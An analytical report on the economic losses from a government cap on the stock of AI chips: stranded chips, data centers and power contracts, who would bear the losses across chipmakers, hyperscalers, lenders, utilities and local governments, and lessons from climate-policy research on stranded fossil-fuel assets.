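At a cap of 100, companies lose between a third and just over half of what they paid for the 60 units. Interest on the money tied up in crated chips would add two to four units to the loss. If suppliers agreed to deliver later, companies could lose less because they would receive newer chips or pay less.

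A cap of 80 forces companies to shut down 20 working units. They would choose the oldest, which have one year left and a book value of only 4 units. Most of the extra loss comes from the new chips, whose use is delayed by another year. A cap of 130 lets companies use half of the order immediately and the rest within two years.

Scarcity rent could offset much of this loss. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the annual rent on an H100 rose by about a tenth of the chip's $40,000 price. If a cap of 100 units raised rents by as much for three years, the owners of the 100 running units would earn extra rent worth 30 units. That is about equal to the loss on the orders, although the extra rent would not necessarily go to the companies that bear the loss.

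The example understates the loss because it assumes an older stock than the real one. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, so most of the real stock is new. If sales had grown at that rate throughout the past five years, 61% of the stock would be in its first year and less than 2% in its fifth. Retirements would then make room for only 15 of the 60 units within three years, and the last 21 would wait five years. The loss at a cap of 100 would rise to between 32 and 47 units, or 54% to 78% of the order.

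Installation also slows when owners keep old chips running longer. SemiAnalysis notes that higher rents make this worthwhile, so scarcity helps the owners of those chips. If it led them to keep their chips for eight years, only 12.5 units would retire each year in the evenly aged fleet, and companies would need almost five years to install the 60 units.

Obsolescence might also slow down. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows by 36% to 66% a year (90% confidence interval), but a worldwide cap would shrink the market for new chips and leave chipmakers less money to develop better ones. If progress slowed, stored chips would hold their value longer.

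### Computing power or megawatts

The worked example does not specify the cap's unit. A government could count computing power, in units such as H100-equivalents, or the electric power the chips draw, in megawatts. The two measures diverge quickly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. That figure may be somewhat out of date, because it comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which predates the wide use of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

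If the cap fixes computing power at today's level and every chip is replaced by one designed five years later, the new chips will do 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as much work per watt. A data center that drew 100 megawatts would then need only 19. Under the Ohio tariff with an 85% minimum payment, the owner would still pay for 85 megawatts until the contract ended. Four fifths of the building's cooling and power equipment would be idle unless the owner found another use for it.

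A cap at today's stock strands no running chips on the day it takes effect, but it can strand most of the buildings and power contracts a few years later. Even if chip efficiency improved by only 20% a year, the fleet would need just 40% of its original power once its chips had been replaced.

Replacing the existing chips with more efficient ones would probably take longer than five years. Electricity accounts for only about $0.05 of the $0.40 hourly cost of running an A100, and the rest is mainly the cost of data-center space. An owner who already has an empty hall therefore saves little by replacing a working chip. A cap on computing power would also prevent the owner from using the new chips to run more H100-equivalents. Some owners would still upgrade to get chips that are better at inference, but many would wait until the old ones failed. Even if chips were retired after five years,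 a fleet as young as today's would still need more than half of its original power after four years, because most of its chips would still be in use.

A cap in megawatts has the opposite effect. Buildings and power contracts stay in full use, and after five years the same electricity supports 5.4 times as much computing power. Old chips become the weak investment. A new chip could do almost four times as much work as a four-year-old one on the same power, so the owner has good reason to replace the old chip early. Companies with chips on order could install them immediately by scrapping old ones, but this would waste working equipment.

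A cap in megawatts would cost investors in buildings and power much less than a cap on computing power, but it would also do much less to hold back AI capability. The megawatt cap would have to fall by 29% a year just to keep computing power constant. Lowering it at that rate would strand the same buildings and power contracts as a cap on computing power.

### Private loss and social loss

The formula adds up owners' losses, some of which are gains to other parties and so aren't losses to society as a whole. A data-center company's cancellation fee, for example, is income to the utility. The utility may already have spent that money on a power line, but the line can still serve other customers. The scarcity rent that owners receive reduces their losses but not society's, because customers pay it.

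Society loses the work that idle equipment could have done. In the worked example, a cap of 100 leaves 60 units unused at first. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, an H100 earned about $8,000 a year above its running cost, or 20% of its original price. At $2.35, it earned about $12,000, or 30%. Customers who stop renting as the rent rises from $1.70 to $2.35 value the computing power at somewhere between those two rents. In the first year, society would therefore lose value equal to the original price of 12 to 18 units. Society bears this loss even if scarcity rent leaves the owners no worse off.

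Money already spent does not belong in the calculation. The half-built hall in the example of the four halls has cost $3 billion and needs another $2 billion. A government deciding whether to let the company finish it should compare the value of the hall's future services with the remaining $2 billion, the running costs and the risks the hall creates. It should leave out the $3 billion, which is gone whatever it decides. By the same reasoning, a finished data center can provide its future services for little further spending, so closing it wastes more than canceling a project that nobody has started.

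Rents can overstate what society would lose. If two AI developers each rent more chips mainly to stay ahead of the other, each is partly paying for an advantage at the other's expense, so they would lose less from a cap that held both back than their rents suggest. Rents can also understate the loss, since many users gain far more from AI than they pay. SemiAnalysis believes that AI tools can deliver ten times their cost in value, though it is an enthusiastic user of them and sells research to the industry. Neither the rents nor the formula includes the harm that a cap might prevent, which a government would have to weigh against the lost work.

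## Who would bear the losses, and could they spread?

Few data centers belong entirely to the company that uses them. One company may own the chips and another the building, and each may have borrowed from lenders with no other link to AI. A cap would do the most damage outside the AI industry if the losses it caused fell on borrowers who could not repay those lenders.

### Who pays for what

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for two thirds of that, and buildings and power supply for the rest. Hyperscalers tend to buy the equipment with their own money, but outside lenders often provide 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power supply. Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on the public market. Morgan Stanley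 expected these funds to supply about $800 billion for AI computing between 2025 and 2028.

How quickly a cap takes effect would influence who loses money. A sudden cap would strand mostly chips, and hyperscalers' shareholders would bear much of the loss. A slower cap would put lenders, landlords and utilities at greater risk.

### How investors reacted to the threat of limits

Share prices in November 2026 give some idea of who investors think would lose. On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout* (Mollman, 2026). Two days later, fear of data-center delays contributed to US stocks' worst day since April 2025. Most of the figures below come from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026).

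| Group | Fall in share price on November 5 |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | AMD 17%, Nvidia 9% |
| Memory makers | Micron 17% |
| Neoclouds | Nebius 15%, CoreWeave 10% |
| Data-center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, more than 14% each |
| Power companies and their suppliers | GE Vernova 7.4%, Constellation 2.5% |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft 3.6%, Amazon and Alphabet 2.2% each |

These three hyperscalers fell less than the S&P 500 index of large US companies, which lost 4.4%. A day earlier, some of the biggest technology companies had risen, while the power producer Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, fell 13% (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Scarcity rent may explain part of the difference, because limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable. Some investors may also have welcomed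 a reason for hyperscalers to spend less.

One day's prices are weak evidence. Investors were already worried about borrowing costs, and some chip companies had just reported disappointing earnings. AMD regained 11% the next day. Investors were also reacting to possible limits on construction, not to a cap on the quantity of AI chips.

### Chipmakers and memory makers

Under a stock cap, chipmakers could sell only replacements. If chips last five years and sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, the chips that wear out in the first year of a cap would equal less than 3% of the previous year's sales, measured in computing power. Replacement sales would not return to the old level until the fifth year. Early upgrades would soften the drop, but chipmakers would still lose more of their business, more quickly, than any other group.

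Most of that loss would be future profit rather than borrowed money. Nvidia has earned enough in the boom to survive a collapse in orders, even if it had to honor its commitments to suppliers. Memory makers own expensive factories, but they can switch part of their production to memory for phones and ordinary computers. Shareholders in Nvidia and the memory makers would lose heavily, but there would be few defaults.

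Chipmakers have also taken on some of their customers' risks. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a $6.3 billion deal from 2025 in which Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through early 2032. If chips already in operation became scarce, CoreWeave would have little unsold capacity and the promise would cost Nvidia almost nothing, but it would be expensive if demand for AI fell at the same time.

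### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Hyperscalers could absorb a very large loss. If a cap stranded a quarter of the $3.2 trillion they have committed, they would lose $800 billion. The seven largest US technology companies, a slightly different group, lost about $1 trillion of market value on November 5, and none of them defaulted. At the end of 2025, Meta's debt was 25% of its capital at book value and only 4% at market value. Oracle is the most likely exception, because it is much smaller than the other four and has borrowed heavily.

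Neoclouds are much less able to absorb losses. In the worked example with a realistically young fleet, a cap at the current stock cost companies 54% to 78% of what they had paid for chips on order. A neocloud that had borrowed three quarters of the price could owe more than those chips were worth. Higher rents on the chips it was already running might cover the gap, but only if its customers' fixed-price contracts were about to end.

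Lenders already consider CoreWeave risky. On November 5, the price of five-year insurance against a default on its debt, sold as a credit default swap, reached a record 12.7% of the insured amount per year. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies roughly a two-in-three chance of default within five years. The actual chance is probably lower, because sellers charge more than their expected losses to compensate for taking the risk.

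AI developers could also struggle to meet their spending commitments. 华尔街见闻 reports that, according to a draft of Anthropic's share-sale documents, the company made a net loss of $42 billion in 2025 and has promised more than $500 billion for computing and infrastructure. A cap would release Anthropic from contracts for computing power that suppliers could no longer deliver, but the company would still need to earn enough from its existing capacity to pay for its remaining commitments.

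### How a cap would pass through one financing structure

Hyperscalers increasingly use separate companies to build their data centers. In a common arrangement described by the Bank for International Settlements, several sponsors put money into such a company, which borrows the rest and repays its lenders from rent. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake, signs long leases and may give guarantees, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

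Meta's Hyperion campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh examines, follows this pattern. Meta began as the sole owner, then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the project's roughly $30 billion cost. That total is about what the buildings and power supply cost for a 2-gigawatt campus like Hyperion, so Meta presumably has to pay for the chips separately.

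Beignet's lenders wanted 20 years of reliable rent, but Meta wanted the option to leave sooner. The contract gives Meta five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. At the end of each lease, Meta can give up all or part of the campus, which then goes up for sale. If the price is below a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This residual value guarantee helped Beignet obtain a credit rating one notch below Meta's.

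Suppose a cap takes effect in 2028 and leaves Meta no room to run AI chips at Hyperion. Beignet can still finish the buildings, so the first lease begins in 2029. If the rent repays the $27 billion in equal installments over 20 years at the bonds' 6.58% interest rate, Meta pays about $2.5 billion a year, or about $10 billion by 2033, for buildings it cannot use as planned.

Suppose Meta then leaves while Beignet still owes its lenders about $24 billion, the guaranteed minimum equals that debt, and a buyer offers $9 billion for the campus.

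| Party | Result |
|---|---|
| Meta | Pays $10bn in rent and $15bn under the guarantee |
| Beignet's lenders | Receive everything they are owed |
| Blue Owl | Loses its $2.5bn stake, apart from any income along the way |

The $15 billion is about a tenth of what Meta planned in July to spend on capital projects in 2026, so Meta could afford it for one campus. But Meta has promised $356 billion for leases that have not begun, and a cap would affect many of those sites at once. If other companies were also selling, each campus would sell for less and any guarantee would cost more. Neither Meta's future rent nor the guarantee is on its balance sheet, so shareholders might not learn the size of the loss until Meta decided to leave.

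The lenders would lose money if Meta could not pay. They might also lose money if a construction ban stopped Beignet from finishing the campus and released Meta from its leases.

Investors have begun to finance chips in a similar way. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a company to borrow about $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, the lease lasts five years and the chip company Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold.

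Under a cap, the resale price of those chips would depend on whether the right to run them passes to the buyer. If it does, the chips could sell for more than they would have without a cap. If it does not, the only domestic buyers would be owners who need replacements, and Broadcom might have to pay under its guarantee just after losing most of its own AI chip sales.

### Private lenders, insurers and pension funds

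Private credit funds get much of their money from insurers and pension funds, so losses on data-center loans would eventually reach people with no direct investment in AI. The funds usually lock up investors' money for years, which makes a sudden run less likely than at a bank but does not prevent the losses.

Pension funds would seldom default, though employers might have to contribute more or members of some plans get smaller pensions. Life insurers are more fragile because they promise fixed payments and hold little capital to absorb losses. An insurer with many loans to neoclouds or half-built sites could get into financial trouble even if the industry's total loss was modest.

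Public bond funds have spread their risk more widely. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) cites Bank of America figures showing that AI companies' share of the main index of US investment-grade corporate bonds (those with low expected default risk) rose from 2.73% at the start of 2025 to 5.14% by late October 2026. If AI bonds lost a fifth of their value, a fund that tracked the index would lose about 1%.

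Regulators can see much less of the private debt. According to Columbia Business School's summary, Van Nieuwerburgh is concerned that the new structures spread AI risk among more investors and make it harder to trace. In PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), the analyst Arun had become less concerned that many data-center loans would need refinancing at the same time, because developers had sold bonds to replace them. Arun still worried that the industry depended on a few companies and that its income did not match its debts.

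### Landlords

A data-center landlord with a hyperscaler as tenant can expect rent until the lease ends. After that, the landlord may fare worse than the tenant. As chips became more efficient under a cap on computing power, the hyperscaler would need fewer halls and would probably give up rented halls before its own. Van Nieuwerburgh also expects hyperscalers to give up rented halls first if demand for computing falls.

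Landlords that rent to neoclouds could lose their income much sooner. Many AI campuses have only one tenant, so a single bankruptcy can leave the landlord with no rent and most of its debt still to repay. A landlord with a fully occupied building, little debt and a lease about to expire might instead gain from a cap set in megawatts, which would keep power connections like its own scarce.

### Utilities and their other customers

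A regulated utility recovers the cost of a new power line or plant through electricity prices over several decades. Each year, the regulator lets it charge customers for running costs, depreciation and a return on the money it has not yet recovered. If a data center closes and no other customer replaces it, the utility asks the regulator to let it collect the same costs from the remaining customers. If the regulator refuses, the utility's shareholders bear the loss.

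Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one data center, depreciates them over 30 years, and earns 8% on the remaining value. Customers have to pay about $113 million in the first full year, $33 million for depreciation and $80 million for the return. If a cap prevents the data center from operating and the utility has no minimum-payment rule, other customers could have to pay the whole $113 million.

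Under a rule like AEP Ohio's, which sets an 85% minimum payment, the data-center company would still pay about $96 million and other customers would pay $17 million. This protects other customers strongly, but even if the protection lasted the full 12 years, the utility would still have $600 million to recover at the end. It would then need about $81 million a year from a new user or from its other customers.

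A minimum payment also depends on whether the company that owes it can pay. A bankrupt developer could not keep paying for an idle site the way a hyperscaler could. Ohio's rule reduces this risk by requiring data-center companies to show that they can meet their obligations. Regulators elsewhere could ask financially weaker companies for a cash deposit or a guarantee from their future tenant.

Independent power producers such as Vistra bear more of the risk themselves, because they sell much of their electricity at market prices and cannot ask a regulator to cover a shortfall. If a cap reduced demand for electricity, wholesale prices would fall, and part of what these producers lost would go to customers as savings. Some households could pay less even if they had to help pay for an unused power line.

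### Local governments

Some local governments tax the computers inside data centers as well as the buildings. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, relies heavily on this tax revenue. Computers lose taxable value quickly, so the county needs owners to keep buying new ones.

A cap at today's stock would therefore reduce tax revenue even if every existing chip kept running. If the cost of computing power kept falling by 33% a year, a replacement fleet would cost about 14% as much as the original after five years. If tax rates stayed the same, revenue from AI chips would eventually fall to a similar share of its original level, unless the cap slowed the decline in prices.

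Local governments rarely default, but they would have to raise other taxes or cut services. Those that relied on data-center income when borrowing for schools or roads would have the most trouble. Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, so they have less revenue to lose.

### Debt markets tightened in autumn 2026

A cap would be more likely to cause defaults if it arrived when companies were already struggling to borrow. In autumn 2026 lenders became more demanding, mainly because AI companies were borrowing so much. Portfolio managers interviewed for Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) did not expect hyperscalers to default, but they wanted higher returns and were reconsidering how much AI debt to hold.

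By early November, hyperscalers had issued $296 billion of debt in 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year. On November 5, investment-grade AI bonds yielded 1.48 percentage points more than US government debt, compared with 0.77 points for the rest of the market. Paying the extra 0.71 points on all of the $440 billion that Goldman expects hyperscalers to borrow in 2027 would cost them about $3.1 billion a year, which is very little for companies of their size.

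Riskier borrowers faced tougher terms. All four high-yield data-center bonds issued since July sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before that, according to 华尔街见闻. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875%. Lenders asked for this extra return even though Meta was the intended user. Borrowing had become so expensive that some projects were barely profitable.

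Banks also became more cautious. Oracle had notified the developer of a New Mexico site that power delays beyond its control should excuse or postpone some of its obligations. Lenders had arranged $18 billion for the project. People familiar with the loan thought Oracle would still have to pay rent, but the notice could lead banks to demand stricter terms. A cap could prompt many such notices at once.

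The boom had continued without the collapse of any major financing. Bank of America expected AI companies to raise about $685 billion in credit markets in 2027, 31% more than in 2026, with private credit providing almost all the increase. If that forecast is right, a cap in 2028 would put more of the loss on lenders whose holdings regulators cannot easily see.

### How much the wider economy depends on the boom

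The data-center boom has added less to the US economy than its size suggests. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the increase was imports, which do not add to US GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, Furman estimated that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points.

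Rising share prices had a similar effect because, as Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains, people spend more when their shares gain value. Furman's estimate of the total effect, including the stock-market boom, was about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment.

In Furman's simulation, if the buildout ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which is far from a recession. Furman cautions that this is one model, and it treats a bust as roughly the reverse of a boom. A chain of defaults has no equivalent in a boom, so the simulation could understate the damage if lenders failed or stopped lending to healthy companies.

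The estimate may also be out of date by the time a cap takes effect. If data-center spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the buildout alone would be adding 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028. Such growth is plausible, as Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports Van Nieuwerburgh's newer projection that AI investment from 2025 to 2032 will average 3.63% of US GDP a year, more than any earlier infrastructure boom in the comparison.

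Countries that make the equipment, especially Taiwan and South Korea, would bear more of the shock, because the imports that limit the boom's contribution to US GDP are their exports. During the November sell-off, South Korea's main share index fell 5.3% in a day and Taiwan's fell 3.2%.

### A model of an AI pause

An investor concerned about their own AI stocks published a much gloomier estimate in 2026. If a two-year international pause in AI development began at the start of 2028, the S&P 500 would fall 27.8% immediately and still be down 17.6% after a year.

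| Sector | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor firms | $8tn | −56% | −50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22tn | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3tn | −69% | −64% |
| AI applications | $4tn | −44% | −34% |
| Other companies | $35tn | −12% | −1% |
| Total | $72tn | −27.8% | −17.6% |

One scenario assumes that during a pause, spending on training falls by 90% and AI capability improves at a fifth of its previous speed. Companies can still sell access to existing models, so AI revenue falls only 2% in 2028 instead of growing 63%. After the pause, regulation halves the rate of progress. Investors sell too much at first, partly because some who borrowed to buy shares must raise cash, and then the rest of the market recovers.

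The result depends most on how much the economy relies on AI and how much AI's value depends on training new models. Varying these two assumptions together gives an immediate fall of 18.9% to 35.9%. The length of the pause matters little, since a one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%.

The length of the pause has little effect because almost all the lost revenue in the model comes after the pause ends. AI revenue in 2040 reaches $200 trillion without a pause, more than the world economy produces today, and $26 trillion with one. The two pause years account for less than 1% of the revenue lost by 2040, before discounting. The forecast therefore mostly reflects slower progress in the 2030s. It will seem far too high to anyone who doubts that economic growth could reach 30% a year by 2040, as the author assumes it would without a pause.

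The figures are also hard to reconcile. The model's output implies a loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, nearly 12 times the assumed value of all the companies in the table. The percentage declines must depend heavily on how the author scales that loss down.

One reader objected that the model seems to equate the stock market with the economy. Investors who sell AI shares can put their money into other companies, and over time workers and capital move too. The lasting economic cost depends mainly on the productivity gains that a pause delays. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a $20 trillion fall in share prices as $20 trillion of lost output.

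If people spent two cents less a year for each dollar they lost, which is a fairly low estimate, a $20 trillion loss would still reduce annual spending by $400 billion, or a little over 1% of current US GDP. Lower interest rates could offset part of that by helping home buyers and companies outside AI. The author expects rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

The pause in this model limits AI development, not the stock of chips. Companies can use chips freed from training to serve more users, so the price of computing power falls. A stock cap would let training continue on existing chips and would tend to raise the price. It would also limit chipmakers to replacement sales, so the 56% fall for semiconductor firms probably understates the loss under a lasting cap. Hyperscalers could do better or worse than the 34% fall, depending on how far higher rents on their existing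 chips offset the lost growth.

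## What does climate policy teach about stranded assets?

Economists and political scientists have spent about 15 years studying what happens when a rule threatens expensive assets that still work. Nearly all of this research concerns coal, oil and gas. A government considering a cap on AI chip stocks could use some of its methods for estimating losses and some of its theories of how owners resist. Other results depend on features of fossil fuels that chips do not share.

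### Unburnable carbon

The debate over stranded assets grew out of the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a chosen level of warming. In *Unburnable Carbon* (Leaton, 2011), the research group Carbon Tracker compared this budget with the world's proven fossil-fuel reserves. For an 80% chance of staying below 2 °C, people could emit another 565 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide by 2050. Burning all proven reserves would release 2,795 gigatonnes, so up to 80% of them were unburnable without carbon capture. The reserves of the largest listed companies alone would release 745 gigatonnes.

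Investors valued fossil-fuel companies as if the companies could sell all their reserves, although many governments had accepted a temperature limit that would prevent it. Carbon Tracker called this mismatch a carbon bubble. On some leading stock exchanges, 20–30% of market value was connected to fossil fuels.

McGlade and Ekins (2015), in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming to 2 °C*, used a model of the economy, the energy system and the climate to find the cheapest way to stay within that limit. In that scenario, a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and more than 80% of coal reserves remain unused until 2050. PRI, a network of investors, notes that the outcome is similar even if companies widely adopt carbon capture from 2025.

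These percentages describe quantities of fuel, not money. At a 10% discount rate, $100 of profit that a coal company expects in 30 years is worth about $6 today. A rule that bans mining most of the company's coal could therefore cost it a much smaller share of its market value, if it would have mined the banned coal last. In this respect, an unmined reserve resembles a data center that a company has only announced.

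### Committed emissions and lock-in

Power plants, factories and vehicles resemble AI chips more than fossil fuel reserves do, because their owners have already paid for them. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated this equipment's committed emissions, the carbon dioxide it would emit if owners ran it as usual until it wore out. For a single plant, these equal its yearly emissions multiplied by its remaining years of life. Tong and colleagues assumed that power plants last 40 years and cars 15.

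Fossil-burning equipment in place in 2018 would emit about 658 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the 420–580 gigatonnes left in the budget for a 50–66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Power plants that companies had proposed or started building would add 188 gigatonnes, bringing the total to 846, or 56–72% of the budget for 2 °C. Tong and colleagues concluded that the 1.5 °C target left no room for new fossil-burning equipment and required owners to retire existing equipment early or run it much less.

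The result depends heavily on how long owners operate their plants. Each extra five years adds roughly 70–100 gigatonnes of emissions. Like owners of old chips, plant owners have good reason to keep running equipment whose cost is sunk. Researchers call this lock-in because past investment largely determines future emissions.

Lock-in is much weaker for AI chips. According to figures from Tong and colleagues, existing industrial equipment will emit about 26 times its present yearly emissions before it wears out, and transport equipment at most 11 times. In the earlier example of a young fleet of chips that last five years, the fleet would do only about 4.4 times its present yearly work before wearing out. If a government banned all new chips, 85% of the computing power would still be running after three years, but none would be left after five.

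Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the atmosphere, so a plant uses up part of the carbon budget every year it runs, and strict climate targets require some working plants to close even if nobody builds another. A cap on the chip stock has no such budget, so owners could run every existing chip until it failed without exceeding a cap set at today's level. The closest equivalent to accumulated carbon is the AI models trained on the chips, which remain after the chips are gone.

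### The cheapest assets to close

Closing an asset early makes the most sense when it does a lot of harm and is worth little. Tong and colleagues valued the world's carbon-emitting equipment at $22 trillion and estimated its future emissions at 658 gigatonnes. Power and industrial equipment accounted for about $5 trillion of the value but 519 gigatonnes of the emissions, or roughly 100 kilograms per dollar. Transport equipment accounted for about two thirds of the value but less than 10% of the emissions, or about 4 kilograms per dollar.

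The US Environmental Protection Agency puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $243. At that price, closing power and industrial equipment early would avoid roughly $25 of damage for each dollar of equipment value lost, compared with about $1 for transport. Customers would still need to replace the electricity, goods or journeys, which would reduce the benefit. No similar estimate exists of the damage from an additional H100, so a government cannot use this calculation to set a chip cap.

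In *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026) used data on companies and plants worldwide to study early closures, and found a "dirty tail" of assets with very high emissions relative to their value. In their model, the best policy retires these first and halves emissions within ten years, even though they assume that a closed plant has no salvage value. The main limit on the transition is how quickly companies can build clean energy, not the cost of stranding dirty assets.

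The model also includes a penalty for closing too much at once, on top of the value of the lost assets. It represents compensation claims, legal delays, cleanup and the costs to workers who lose their jobs:

Penalty = constant × (amount retired in a year)² ÷ stock of dirty assets

With 100 units of dirty assets, retiring 20 in one year gives a penalty of 4 times the constant. Retiring 10 in each of two years gives a penalty of about 2.1 times the constant, because the stock is 100 in the first year and 90 in the second. Spreading the closures over two years nearly halves the penalty. A cap below the existing chip stock would create similar legal and practical problems, so the argument for gradual closures probably also supports lowering the cap in steps.

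AI chips have no equivalent of the small number of dirty power plants that produce a disproportionate share of emissions. The oldest chips are the cheapest to switch off, but they are also the least useful for training frontier models and make up a tiny part of the stock. The most dangerous activity may be concentrated in a few very large training runs, but a company can move those runs from one group of chips to another, so shutting down a particular group achieves little unless the company has no others to use.

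### How much fossil-fuel owners could lose

Two of the best-known loss estimates are in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) and *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues, 2022). Both teams compared the income investors expected with the income they would receive after a change in climate policy, and discounted the difference to the present. The estimates are not independent, because the teams share several members and used the same family of models.

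| | Mercure and colleagues | Semieniuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Coal, oil and gas | Oil and gas production |
| Investors expect | Fuel demand projected by the International Energy Agency | Current policies continue, with 3.5 °C of warming |
| What happens instead | Policies give a 75% chance of staying below 2 °C | The EU and East Asia meet their net-zero targets, with 2 °C of warming |
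| Period | To 2035 | 15 years from 2022 |
| Discount rate | 10% | 6% |
| Loss | $4tn | $1.4tn |

The $4 trillion is the top of a range that starts at $1 trillion. Losses would reach that level if low-cost producers, mainly in the Middle East, maintain or raise output as demand falls. Prices would then drop further and push higher-cost producers in Canada, Russia and the United States out of the market. Without discounting, the loss is $12 trillion.

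Mercure and colleagues also measured the loss against their own projection, in which solar power and electric vehicles reduced fuel demand even without new climate policy. This lowered the estimate from $4 trillion to $3 trillion. The other $1 trillion came from investors' overoptimism about demand. An estimate of losses from an AI chip cap likewise needs to exclude those that overoptimism would cause without the cap.

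Semieniuk and colleagues went further in tracing who would bear the loss. They started with 43,439 oil and gas sites and the price each site needs to break even. When expected demand falls, oil and gas prices fall too, and sites that need a higher price become unprofitable. They then followed the losses from the sites to the companies that operate them, and through a network of 1.8 million companies to governments and individuals.

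Only 39% of the losses arose at sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but investors there ultimately bore 55%. Governments bore 34% of the total, mostly outside the OECD, and individuals bore more than half. Pension funds directly bore $90 billion. The losses exceeded shareholders' equity at 239 companies, which had combined debts of $361 billion. A data center's location would be an equally poor guide to who loses from a cap. Tracing those losses would be harder, though, because much of the money at risk in data centers is private debt, whereas Semieniuk and colleagues traced losses through shares.

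Neither loss estimate measures the cost to the whole economy. Mercure and colleagues found large effects on individual countries but a change of less than 1% in world GDP, because fuel importers such as the EU and China gained much of what exporters lost. Lost profits also exclude the lost revenue that would have gone to wages and suppliers, which Semieniuk and colleagues found was about four times as large.

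### Whether investors already expect the loss

A carbon bubble exists only if investors ignore the chance of strict climate policy when they value shares. Some critics argue that investors have considered such policy and think it is unlikely or far off. High share prices would then reflect reasonable doubts about governments' promises.

Recent events in the United States support those doubts. Owners expected to retire 8 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity in 2025, but retired only 2.6 gigawatts after the Department of Energy ordered large plants to stay open, according to Modern Power Systems. Investors may also expect governments to rescue them, which Semieniuk and colleagues warn could keep money flowing into drilling that will never pay off.

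Share prices can also include part of the risk. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion without a strict climate policy and $60 billion with one. If investors think the policy has a 25% chance of passing and do not demand extra return for the risk, the company's shares are worth $90 billion. Passing the policy then lowers their value by $30 billion, and abandoning it adds $10 billion. *The Risk of Policy Tipping and Stranded Carbon Assets* (2019) describes how such revaluations happen as soon as expectations change, well before any fuel becomes unsaleable.

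The fall in AI shares on November 5, 2026 was probably a revaluation of this kind. The size of the fall does not show the full loss a cap would cause, because nobody knows how much the probability of limits changed that day. If investors came to expect a cap, share prices would fall less when it passed, but shareholders would already have taken part of the loss.

Investors' beliefs are also hard to establish, so Semieniuk and colleagues calculated losses under four shifts in expectations. The size of the loss varied, but all four transferred losses to investors in rich countries.

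### Why moderate policies may not last

Investors have to judge whether a government will keep its promises after they have spent their money. *All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models an energy sector in which the government cares about tax revenue and about groups that lobby it. The government can announce a carbon tax but cannot commit to keeping it.

Suppose a government announces a tax that leaves the owner of a new gas plant just enough income to repay the investment. Once the plant exists, the owner will keep running it even if a higher tax leaves too little to repay the investment. The government can then raise the tax to get more revenue without closing the plant, or lower it to help the owner. Investors who expect an increase will not build, and those who expect a cut will build more than the announced tax was supposed to allow.

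In the model, this problem leads the government either to charge no carbon tax or to set it so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. Investors correctly anticipate either outcome, so no assets are stranded, but the threat of stranding still rules out moderate taxes.

Which climate policy wins depends on the owners of land and fossil fuels, both of which are in fixed supply. The lobbying power of energy companies does not determine the outcome. PIK's *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019) explains that landowners can gain from a strict policy because wind farms, solar farms and energy crops all need land.

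The prediction is too stark, since many governments have carbon prices that are neither zero nor prohibitive. But a cap set between the number of chips already running and the number planned could face the same problem. Companies that expected the government to relent might keep buying chips, and their losses would then increase the pressure on the government to relent. Steckel thinks a tax on carbon-intensive investment is less vulnerable to reversal than a tax on emissions. By the same logic, a limit on chip production or sales, which applies before companies invest, should be more credible than a rule that forbids them to switch on chips they have already bought.

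### The price of sparing existing assets

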